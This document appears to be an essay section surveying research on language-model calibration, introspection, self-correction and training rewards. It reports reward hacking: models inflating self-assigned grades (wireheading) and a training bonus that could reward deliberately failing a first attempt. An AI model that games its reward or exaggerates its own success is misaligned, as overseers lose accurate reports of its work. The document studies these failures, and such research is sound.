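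A model can also act on its confidence when that confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. Gemma's confidence had an AUC of only 0.62 for separating right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o got 36.3% of the questions wrong when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it declined 56.6%, enough in principle to avoid every error, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

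### Whether they take the cost of errors into account

How confident a model should be before it answers depends on the cost of a mistake. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point, declining would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose λ points. If a model has a probability *c* of being right, answering earns *c* − (1 − *c*)λ on average. This is positive only when

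*c* > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

The model should answer if its confidence is above 50% when λ is 1, 91% when λ is 10, and 99% when λ is 100.

The models went on answering almost everything, even at a penalty of 100. The confidence they reported, in words or numbers, also stayed about the same, which is reasonable because a penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. But few of their answers to hard questions can have deserved 99% confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made hardly any difference.

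Wang and colleagues then used the formula to decide whether each model should answer, based on its stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score from −0.54 to −0.09, after scaling for the size of the penalty. The other nine models also improved, but all ten still scored below zero, the score they would have got by never answering.

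The reason is that the stated confidences were far too high. These are some of the results on the same test, with penalties of 10 or more:

| Model | Average stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 85% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with extended reasoning | 76% | 0.47 | 0.42 |

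Stating 50% confidence every time would have given a Brier score of 0.25, better than any of the ten models achieved. Wang and colleagues say that models often know how uncertain they are but fail to act on it. That seems too generous for these questions. The test is unusually hard, and newer models may do better than those in the paper, which came out in January 2026. Still, these results are a reason not to treat a model's stated confidence like a careful person's.

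Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence, like token probabilities, helped to predict when each of their four models would decline to answer. This can be consistent with the results above, because they studied *which* questions a model declines, while Wang and colleagues studied whether it declines *more often* when the penalty for mistakes rises. A model could decline the questions it is least sure about without declining more often as the penalty rises.

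The prompts also differed. Kumaran and colleagues told the models that some questions might have no correct option, though all of them had one, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". In another experiment, they stated the required confidence directly instead of leaving the models to work it out from a penalty. GPT-4o declined more often as the requirement rose, but it was far too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it still declined half the time at a requirement of only about 46%. Given the same prompt, Gemma declined fewer than 5% of the questions until the requirement reached 80%, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find one that worked well. Whether a model acts on its confidence apparently depends a good deal on the wording of the prompt.

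### Where stated confidence comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) contrasts two explanations of a model's stated confidence. The confidence might reflect the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer, or it might come from a separate evaluation of how well the answer fits the question.

Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that a model's stated confidence comes partly from an evaluation separate from the probability it assigns to its chosen option. The correlation between the two was about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, the activations just before the answer predicted both, but mostly through different information. However, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did.

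A model might judge whether its answer is right as an outsider would, by looking at the question and the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Song and colleagues that compared models' judgments about whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities they gave to those sentences. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

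### Predicting its own behaviour better than others can

If a model has privileged access to itself, it should predict its own behaviour better than another model that has seen the same examples of that behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Looking Inward* with questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" They trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, trained a different model on the same examples, and tested both on new kinds of prompts.

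Llama 3.1 70B correctly predicted its own behaviour 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, correctly predicted Llama's only 31.8% of the time. Likewise, GPT-4o correctly predicted its own behaviour 49.4% of the time, while Llama correctly predicted GPT-4o's 36.6% of the time. More examples didn't close the gap, as the accuracy of the model predicting the other levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

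Binder and colleagues suggest that the model computes the reply it would give and then identifies the second character of that reply, before writing anything. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties of longer replies, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Before training, the models were not much better at predicting their own replies than someone who always gave the most common answer.

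In one negative result, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether hints or questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway them. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5% accuracy. A model may therefore have special access to what it is about to say but not to whether it is about to make this kind of error.

In a later paper, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), models learned to explain their own internal features better than other models did, including more capable ones. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations from other model families do. These experiments compare explanations, though, and a model might accurately explain how it reached an answer without noticing that the answer is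 wrong.

### Noticing a change in its own activations

Researchers can also test self-knowledge by changing something inside a model and checking whether it can detect the change. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) did this with several of Anthropic's Claude models. To represent a concept such as dust, he recorded a model's activations on a prompt about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject a thought into its network, added the dust pattern to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

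To succeed, the model had to report an injected thought before mentioning the word for it, and then name it correctly. If it had mentioned the word first, it might have inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials with the best injection layer and strength, and never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. Injecting concepts before unrelated yes-or-no questions didn't make it answer "yes" more often, so the injections weren't simply making the model more agreeable in general.

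The model still usually failed to detect injected concepts. After an injection of "ocean", it replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept clearly affected the model's reply, but not its judgment about whether a thought had been injected.

Lindsey also inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But if he had injected the model's internal pattern for "bread" before the word appeared, the model tended to accept the word as intentional. The model seems to compare its output with a trace of what it was about to output. This could help an agent catch a slip, but not an error that was already part of its planned output.

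Other researchers have questioned how much of this is introspection. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment with large models whose internals are public. The models could often tell that something unusual had happened but couldn't identify the injected concept, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises the question of whether a model that detects an injection is representing its own state or only reacting to an irregularity. *Latent Introspection* (2026) mentions a finding that models couldn't reliably tell a change to their activations from a similar change to the input text, which supports the second reading.

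Training can greatly improve detection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a model trained for the task detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. But the paper warns that such training may create a mechanism specific to that task rather than reveal a general ability.

An agent that needs to catch its own mistakes would benefit from a signal that something is wrong, even if the signal didn't identify the problem. But ordinary mistakes may not trigger it. An injected pattern disturbs the model from outside, whereas a model that neglects base rates is working as it normally does. Lindsey's 20% figure is therefore weak evidence of how many of its own errors a model would notice.

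### Why training produces guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models make confident false statements partly because of how developers grade them. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing never scores lower than admitting ignorance. On 1,000 questions where a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing every time earns about 100 points and produces about 900 false statements, while always answering "I don't know" earns 0 points.

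Kalai and colleagues expect a model to make some false statements even before anyone grades it, because it learns to produce plausible text and will sometimes produce falsehoods it can't distinguish from facts. They attribute the falsehoods that remain after further training to the way models are graded. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists well-known tests that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA for science, SWE-bench for programming, and Humanity's Last Exam.

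Kalai and colleagues recommend changing how the main tests are scored rather than adding new tests for hallucination. If developers want a model to do well on the main tests, a separate test that rewards caution will have little influence. Wang and colleagues' experiment suggests that the new scoring would also have to affect training, because announcing a penalty in the prompt did little to change models that had already learned to answer everything.

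### Rewarding accurate confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earn a high reward. For reasoning problems, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This reward doesn't depend on the confidence the model reports, so it doesn't train the model to report its confidence accurately.

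*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduces a method called RLCR, in which the model also reports a confidence *q* and the reward includes a Brier-type penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes out the formula, which in plain notation is

reward = *correct* − (*q* − *correct*)²

where *correct* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0.

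If the model has a probability *p* of being right, its average reward is

*p* − [*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²]

Suppose *p* is 0.7. Reporting full confidence gives an average reward of 0.40, reporting 50% gives 0.45, and reporting 70% gives 0.49, the maximum. In general, the best report is *q* = *p*, and the average reward is then *p*². The reward still favors accuracy, because raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.8 raises the maximum average reward from 0.49 to 0.64.

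Some penalties that encourage honesty would not work here because they can make a deliberate wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. The logarithmic penalty, which is −log *q* for a right answer and −log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, also makes *q* = *p* the best report. But a model with a 30% chance of being right would get an average reward of about −0.31 by trying its best and reporting 30%, compared with 0 by deliberately answering wrong and reporting 0%. With the Brier penalty, an honest attempt gets an average reward of *p*², so it never does worse than a deliberate failure.

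*Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while RLCR improved it and kept accuracy high. Both results also held on types of questions not used in training. RLCR also did better than a separate classifier that assigned confidence to finished answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by using the model's confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

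The Brier score also rewards a model for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't determine how the model does so. The model could use signals like those Orgad and colleagues found in the activations, or it could just learn which topics are hard. Knowing which topics are hard would do little to help it detect an unusual mistake on an easy question.

The method also requires problems with checkable answers, so it is harder to apply when an agent works for hours and its final product is difficult to grade.

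### Confidence over long tasks

In a long task, it is less obvious what an agent's confidence should be about. Several actions may be reasonable at a given step, so "this step is correct" may not have a clear meaning. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) therefore proposes defining an agent's confidence at each step as the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

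Small chances of error can add up over a long task. If a task has 20 steps, each with an independent 95% chance of going right, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is 36%. Real errors are often not independent, and often don't ruin the result. But *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that an early misjudgment can lead to larger errors later, and that tools add more uncertainty.

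Agents seem to overestimate their chances of success. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents that were halfway through long tasks reported an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of the attempts succeeded. By the end, their confidence had fallen to 65% and their expected calibration error had fallen from 0.46 to 0.34, but a warning at that point comes too late to save most of the work. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents based on GPT-5.1 were overconfident on all five tests with every method tested, with calibration errors between 0.24 and 0.66.

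One response is to combine the confidence from different steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) compares an agent's final confidence with its average and lowest confidence across steps. On one test of ReAct, a standard agent design that alternates reasoning with actions, the calibration error fell from 0.31 using the final figure to 0.29 using the average and 0.26 using the lowest. A single low-confidence step may be a better sign of failure than the agent's final confidence.

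The product of the confidences shrinks as the number of steps grows. Longer attempts may also fail more often because the tasks are harder, so a low product could predict failure even if the individual confidences were meaningless. *Uncertainty Decomposition* checked for this by replacing the agents' confidences with random numbers, and separately by using only the length of the attempt. The problem was small on one test but more noticeable on others. Asking agents to keep track of their uncertainty also slightly lowered their average success rate, from 28.6% with the simplest method to 27.0% with the most elaborate.

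Reviewing finished work doesn't reliably improve agents' self-assessment either. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents' estimates of their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate. Estimates made before the task, when agents had less information, tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. Perhaps reading their own work leads agents to overrate it, much as Kadavath and colleagues' models overrated the plausibility of their own answers. The best calibration came from telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work had succeeded.

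## Whether language models can find and repair their own errors

A model that can recognize some of its wrong answers still has to correct them. Suppose an agent writes a function that crashes when it receives an empty list. To handle the error fully, the agent has to notice that something is wrong, find the faulty line, fix it, and avoid writing the same bug later. It can do some of these things and fail at others. After a failed test, for instance, it knows that something is wrong but may rewrite the wrong line.

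### Reviewing an answer without help

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, studied what happens when a model revises its answers without outside information. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and then used the review to answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common sense fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

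Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that some of these gains came from stopping the reviews as soon as the answer was right, which requires knowing the right answer. With this help, GPT-3.5 went from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions, but guessing would have done nearly as well. Each question has five options, so two more guesses among the remaining four would fix half of the wrong answers and raise the score to 87.9%. The maths problems are a better test because guessing is useless there. GPT-3.5 went from 75.9% to 84.3% on them, so it could repair some of its mistakes when told which answers were wrong.

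Unaided review can do harm even if a model fixes many of its mistakes. Let *p* be the model's accuracy before the review, *f* the share of its wrong answers that it fixes, and *s* the share of its right answers that it spoils. The review helps only if (1 − *p*) × *f* is greater than *p* × *s*, or

*f* ÷ *s* > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*)

For revision to improve on an accuracy of 95.5%, a model has to be at least 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. The required ratio rises with the model's initial accuracy, so more accurate models have to be more selective about which answers they change.

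A fair test should also account for how many responses each method uses. Several copies of GPT-3.5 that debated their answers got 83.0% of the maths problems right, using nine responses per problem. Taking the most common of nine separate answers got 88.2% right.

Part of the difficulty is locating errors. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) describes an experiment in which leading models could not reliably find mistakes even in simple, unambiguous cases. Knowing that something is wrong may not be enough to fix it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of program repair in which strong models were shown test cases but not the desired outcomes, and still couldn't correct their code.

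### The same error in someone else's text

A model may fail to correct an error because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it doesn't apply knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated these explanations by placing the same error in either the user's message or the model's own reply. For example, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3, or the user only asks the question and the model's reply already begins with "The answer is 3". Tsui then let the model continue and checked whether it reached the right answer.

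The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply ÷ accuracy when it is in the user's message)

A model's blind spot is the percentage drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own instead of a user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error, but 20% of the time after its own, has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 models that don't reason at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

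Tsui had written these errors into the models' replies, so the models hadn't made them themselves. He also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. It is unclear how many of the rest they could have recognised. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes having models review their work in a separate session, where it no longer looks like their own. On Tsui's figures, that change alone would let models catch at best about one in ten of the errors they now leave uncorrected.

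Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. Developers teach models to converse by having them imitate good replies, which seldom contain a mistake followed by a correction. In five widely used collections of such replies, the typical example contained no words like "wait" or "hold on". After Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that did include corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Almost none of the examples were about maths, but the model also got better at correcting maths errors.

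Adding the single word "Wait" after the error was simpler and worked even better, reducing the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 86.8%. The models evidently could have corrected many of the errors but didn't start to without the added word. However, every reply in this test contained an error, so a model that treated everything it had written as suspect would have done well. The test doesn't measure how often adding "Wait" would lead a model to abandon a right answer.

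The 2023 results also no longer describe the models that developers use for difficult problems. Reasoning models write out many steps before they answer, and developers train many of them by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. During this training, a model can start with a wrong approach, abandon it, and still earn the full reward. Tsui found that reasoning models had small blind spots or none. One 70-billion-parameter model, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, solved 91.6% of school maths problems when the error was in its own text and 88.9% when it was in the user's.

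Qwen3 models can answer with or without extended reasoning, and they show the blind spot only without it, so how well the same network corrects itself depends on the mode. These tests cover correcting errors while the model is still working, which may be easier than withdrawing an answer it has already given.

### Rewarding a model for fixing its answer

Kumar and colleagues developed a method called SCoRe to train models to improve a finished answer. They first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate examples in which a wrong solution to a maths problem is followed by a right one. The model mostly learned to leave its answers unchanged. When they added examples in which a right solution is followed by another right one, it stopped correcting anything.

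Another weakness of imitation is that the examples contain an older model's mistakes. During training, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of wrong answers but worse at correcting its own current answers.

Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model practises on its own current answers. But ordinary reinforcement learning with two attempts didn't teach self-correction either. Both attempts improved, but the gap between them stayed the same. A model can earn the full reward by getting its first answer right and repeating it, and on the training problems this works as well as learning to correct mistakes.

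SCoRe therefore has two stages:

1. The model earns a reward only for its second attempt, and a penalty keeps its first attempts close to those of the original model. It can't improve by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to revise.
2. The model earns a reward for both attempts, plus a bonus of α × (second score − first score), where a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0.

With α set to 2 for illustration, the total rewards are:

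| First attempt | Second attempt | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The bonus penalizes changing a right answer to a wrong one. But it also rewards a wrong answer followed by a right one more than two right answers, so a model trained on these totals could score higher by failing its first attempt on purpose. There is no sign that this happened, since first attempts were right 60.0% of the time whether or not Kumar and colleagues used the bonus.

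These are their results on a set of competition maths problems, where "fixed" and "spoiled" are percentages of all problems:

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Imitating corrections and repeated right answers | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

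On maths, the model's accuracy fell 11.2 points between attempts without SCoRe training and rose 4.4 points with it. Of this 15.6-point difference, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers, so SCoRe mainly taught the model when not to change an answer.

The training did teach Gemini 1.0 Pro to repair its errors on programming problems. On its second attempt, the model corrected its answers to 15.2% of all problems, up from 7.9% before the training.

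The programming experiments also show that a model can learn to repair faulty programs without learning to recognise which of its own programs are faulty. In one test, the model was asked to repair programs identified as wrong. Training it to imitate corrections raised its success rate from 47.3% to 59.8%, almost as high as SCoRe's 60.6%. But when the same trained model reviewed its own programs, which might or might not be wrong, its accuracy fell by 1.8 points.

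### When someone objects

A user's objection can help a model notice an error, but only if the model can tell good objections from bad ones. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer questions and then challenged every answer, for example with "Are you sure?" The models changed 46% of their answers, and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

All ten models were more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one, so their changes weren't random. GPT-4 changed 30% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. But about 88% of its answers were initially right, so it changed many more right answers than wrong ones.

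Laban and colleagues challenged right and wrong answers alike, so their challenges carried no information about whether an answer was correct. The models could not have known this, and in ordinary conversation people probably do ask "Are you sure?" more often after a wrong answer. That could justify slightly lower confidence, but hardly changing 46% of answers. The wording also mattered more than it should have. "Are you absolutely certain about that?" lowered accuracy by 7 points, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered it by 23.

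In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two latitudes was correct for a city. They then gave the models a second model's answer and stated accuracy, which made the strength of the objection explicit. The researchers invented the second model, so they could choose both.

It is easy to calculate what the first model should do. If its confidence in its answer is *c*, and an adviser with accuracy *a* disagrees, its odds should become

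[*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)] × [(1 − *a*) ÷ *a*]

These odds favour the other answer only if *c* is less than *a*. So the model should switch if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence, and otherwise keep its answer.

Gemma 3 12B had a threshold of this kind, but in the wrong place. These results are for trials in which the model couldn't see its first answer:

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch if confidence is below | Usually switched if confidence was below |
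|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

Advice that is right half the time on a question with two options gives no information, but Gemma treated it as if it were right 77% of the time. Overall, contrary advice changed the model's confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supportive advice changed it by almost exactly the right amount.

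Gemma switched answers after contrary advice 39% of the time when it could see its first answer, compared with 85% when that answer was hidden. Seeing the answer raised its confidence by about 0.21, even when it received no advice. This is close to violating Independence, since the model was treating its own conclusion as extra evidence for that conclusion. When the researchers replaced the displayed answer with an obviously wrong one, Gemma usually changed its answer, so it wasn't blindly copying.

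The two biases push in opposite directions, so Gemma was only slightly too confident on average when its first answer was visible and an adviser disagreed. But this doesn't mean it weighed the objection properly, and the biases could easily balance differently in another setting.

Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, tested whether training makes models better at judging objections. They had 17 challengers, most of them other models, argue for their own answers against Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B. When Qwen was right and its challenger wrong, it kept its answer 53% of the time. When the challenger was right and Qwen wrong, Qwen ended up with the right answer 84% of the time. Gemma was even more compliant, with corresponding rates of 25% and 93%.

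Training the models to answer more accurately didn't help, and neither did SCoRe. SCoRe teaches a model to review its work, but nobody argues with it during the training. In Abbasloo and Cheng's method, the model argues with itself:

1. It answers a question.
2. In a separate context, it makes the strongest case it can against that answer, whether or not the answer is right.
3. It returns to the first context, rules on whether the opposing answer is correct, and gives a final answer.

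The model earns rewards for a right first answer, a right final answer and a correct ruling. It loses 0.5 for abandoning a right answer and 0.5 for rejecting a correct challenge. If only the first penalty applied, the model could learn never to change its answer. It earns nothing for the opposing argument, so it has no incentive to make that argument weak.

After this training, Qwen kept 89% of its right answers against wrong challengers, but it accepted only 53% of correct challenges, down from 84%. The change is a net improvement if Qwen is right in more than about 46% of the disagreements in which one side is right. Against a much better-informed challenger, the earlier, more compliant model could do better.

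The training made the model more stubborn when challenged, but also more selective about which answers it kept. A model that ignored challenges would keep right and wrong answers equally often. Before the training, this model's odds of keeping an answer were 6.0 times as high when the answer was right as when it was wrong, and afterwards they were 9.1 times as high. On nine public tests, the share of its answers that were right after a challenge rose from 50.0% to 55.9%.

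The content of the opposing arguments seems to matter. When the objections in training had nothing to do with the answer, Qwen gained less than half as much.

### Warnings and stored lessons

Most of these models received vague warnings. Huang and colleagues told models to review their answers carefully and report serious problems, and the instruction used with SCoRe says only that there might be an error. A more specific warning, such as "you tend to give too little weight to base rates", would show a model where to look and which way to correct. None of these experiments tests whether such a warning reduces the error it names.

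An earlier paper had found that models did better on a writing task with set requirements when they reviewed their drafts. The review instructions stated the requirements more clearly than the original instructions had. When Huang and colleagues put the clearer instructions at the start, the first drafts scored 81.8, compared with 61.1 for drafts written under the original instructions and then reviewed. Reviewing the better drafts lowered their score to 75.1. Telling a model in advance what it might leave out can therefore work better than asking it to check afterwards, although following a requirement is easier than correcting a habit of reasoning.

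Some agents learn from experience without any change to their network. After a task, such an agent stores a full record of what it did, a short lesson such as "check the filters before you search", or both, and it retrieves this material when it faces a similar task. The material can serve as a warning against repeating an error, provided the agent uses it.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, tested whether agents use the records and lessons they store. They tampered with this material in four agent designs, running on 13 models, and measured how much performance changed. Emptying the records of past successes or replacing them with irrelevant ones usually made agents do much worse, but garbling the lessons or swapping them for unrelated advice hardly changed performance.

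The detailed records may have made the lessons unnecessary. To test this, Zhao and colleagues used an agent that stores only lessons. Deleting the lessons made it worse at tasks on websites, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols made little difference. The agent apparently benefited more from having something in that position than from what the lessons said.

If the content of the original lesson had helped, the agent should have done worse without it, even if it sensibly ignored the garbled or irrelevant replacement. Zhao and colleagues find two reasons it didn't. Many lessons were too vague to guide any particular action, and agents paid more attention to their immediate context than to the lessons. Larger models performed better overall but were no more responsive to the lessons.

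The difference between records and lessons was smaller on questions in the study that required mainly general knowledge. On most of the other tasks, an agent would probably do better to store a worked example of the corrected task than a rule it had drawn from that task. This is a problem for correcting a general tendency, because a record of one library review doesn't provide a rule for later reviews.

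### When the model's own judgment is the reward

Further training is another way to make a correction last, because it changes the network itself. It requires a reward, and many tasks have no automatic way to check answers. Developers could let the model grade its own work, but it might then learn to give its answers higher grades without improving them.

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. ("Wireheading" means tampering with one's own reward signal.) In one condition, the model graded its own answer, and the grade was its reward. In another, it graded its answer, but the reward came from an outside measure. In a third, it gave no grade.

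When Llama's own grades were its training reward, it soon gave its one-sentence summaries of news articles about 0.95 out of 1. The summaries scored about 0.05 on the outside measure, compared with about 0.20 for a model trained on that measure. A model that grades itself can get the highest possible reward by giving every summary a 1, so the reward does not favor better summaries.

Grades exceeded the outside score by about 0.92 when they determined the reward, and by about 0.55 when they didn't. Africa and Ting describe the 0.55 as ordinary overconfidence. Part of it may come from the outside score, which measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary, so a good summary in different words would score poorly. The difference between the two conditions is better evidence, because both used the same measure.

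Self-grading did less damage where answers were clearly right or wrong. Grades were about 0.20 too high when the task was to judge whether film reviews were positive. Mistral got 75% of simple arithmetic problems right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and still exaggerate its success.

Self-judgment doesn't always fail this way. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model learned from grades given by its own previous version. Afterward, its choice between two answers matched human preferences 80.4% of the time, up from 78.7%. Such a model can't raise its reward by changing how it grades, because the grader is fixed, but it can still learn to produce whatever the earlier version overrates.

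A model can also generate its own reward without grading its answers. It answers the same question many times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward. Suppose a model gets one question right in 60% of its attempts, and on another gives the same wrong answer in 60% of them and the right answer in the rest. Training will push both 60% figures towards 100%. The model's average accuracy stays at 50%, but its attempts no longer disagree, and that disagreement was a useful sign of error. In the extreme case, the model could earn the full reward by giving the same answer to every question.

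*Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving* (2026) compares training on checked answers with two methods that don't use them, Self-Harmony and Co-Reward. In one comparison across eight tests, training on checked answers led to an average score of 34.1, and the other methods to 27.4 and 27.1. The gap was especially large on hard competition maths, where the scores on the 2024 problems were 19.3 with checked answers and 8.4 and 9.4 without. On tests of science and general knowledge, however, Self-Harmony did slightly better than training on checked answers.

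Some designs combine a model's self-judgment with an outside check. In *Utilizing and Calibrating Hindsight Process Rewards via Reinforcement with Mutual Information Self-Evaluation* (2026), an agent rates its own actions and earns an extra reward when its ratings match how often it completes tasks. Without the extra reward, the agent rated itself higher but completed fewer tasks. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) has models write the criteria for their own answers. Because a model could choose trivial criteria, a separate part of the reward depends on how well each answer meets criteria that the model did not write.

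*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains programming agents and limits how much an agent's judgment of its own attempts can affect its reward, so that an attempt that passes the outside check always earns more than one that fails. For example, if passing is worth 1, failing is worth 0, and the agent's judgment can add or subtract at most 0.4, the worst successful attempt earns 0.6 and the best failure earns 0.4. The method also compares attempts with one another, so an agent gains nothing by rating them all more highly.

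This prevents an agent's favorable judgment of its own work from overriding a failed test. But when every attempt at a problem fails, only the agent's judgment distinguishes the attempts, so it determines which failed attempt the agent learns to imitate. This is likely to happen on the hardest problems, where the agent's judgment may be least reliable.

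## When an agent should keep a conclusion that its own check rejects

An agent that reviews its own work will sometimes reject a conclusion it reached by good reasoning. In Agolli's case of the software library, an agent correctly concludes that a function is vulnerable, but a reliable evaluator mistakenly warns that its investigation was probably defective. Suppose the agent's self-assessment relies on this warning and rejects the conclusion. A developer could make the agent withdraw the conclusion by adding what Agolli calls a veto, a component that removes every conclusion the self-assessment rejects. Agolli argues that a veto can make an agent worse at distinguishing sound conclusions from unsound ones, even if the self-assessment is usually right.

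Here, a conclusion is sound if the agent reasoned competently from the information it had, even if the conclusion is false.

### Why deferring looks like the best policy

A ban on epistemic akrasia would not be enough to justify letting the check veto a conclusion, and the better argument for the veto is practical. The ban would forbid the agent to keep a conclusion it judges unjustified, but the agent could comply by giving up either the conclusion or the judgment. Defenders of defeat would have the agent give up the conclusion, Titelbaum would have it give up the judgment, and level-splitters would let it keep both.

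In *Dispositional Evaluations and Defeat*, Lasonen-Aarnio imagines Lobelia, who works through real forensic cases in a mountain hut. Lobelia correctly identifies a culprit, and then a doctor friend mistakenly warns her that she has hypoxia. Ideally, Lobelia would ignore such warnings only when they were mistaken, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks no ordinary human could be disposed to do this. Similarly, she says, climbers would save time by checking their knots only after making a mistake, but they would have to be sensitive to a mistake they had failed to notice.

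So Lobelia can be someone who keeps her beliefs after such warnings or someone who gives them up. If the warnings are accurate 90% of the time, most of the beliefs she kept would be false, and giving them up is the better disposition. (If the doctor had only mentioned a 10% chance of hypoxia, keeping them might be better.)

Agolli accepts this reasoning for agents like Lobelia but denies that it covers every AI agent. The argument goes roughly like this:

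1. An agent that can't distinguish accurate warnings from misleading ones has to keep all the conclusions it receives such warnings about or give them all up.
2. If the warnings are usually accurate, it does better to give them all up.
3. But an AI agent might have an internal signal that is more common when its reasoning was sound, and use this signal to decide which conclusions to keep.
4. The agent's self-assessment might be unable to use the signal.
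5. If the signal is good enough, following it works better than giving up every conclusion after a warning.
6. The agent can then do better by keeping some conclusions that its self-assessment rejects, and a veto would make it worse.

The third and fourth steps describe what Agolli calls a dissociated agent. We normally assume that a person who has some sense of whether her reasoning went well can use it when she judges that reasoning. The experiments on language models give some reason to doubt that models can do the same. Probes find signs of error that models don't report, a model's confidence predicts whether it will change its answer when given contrary advice, and models usually fail to detect changes to their own activations.

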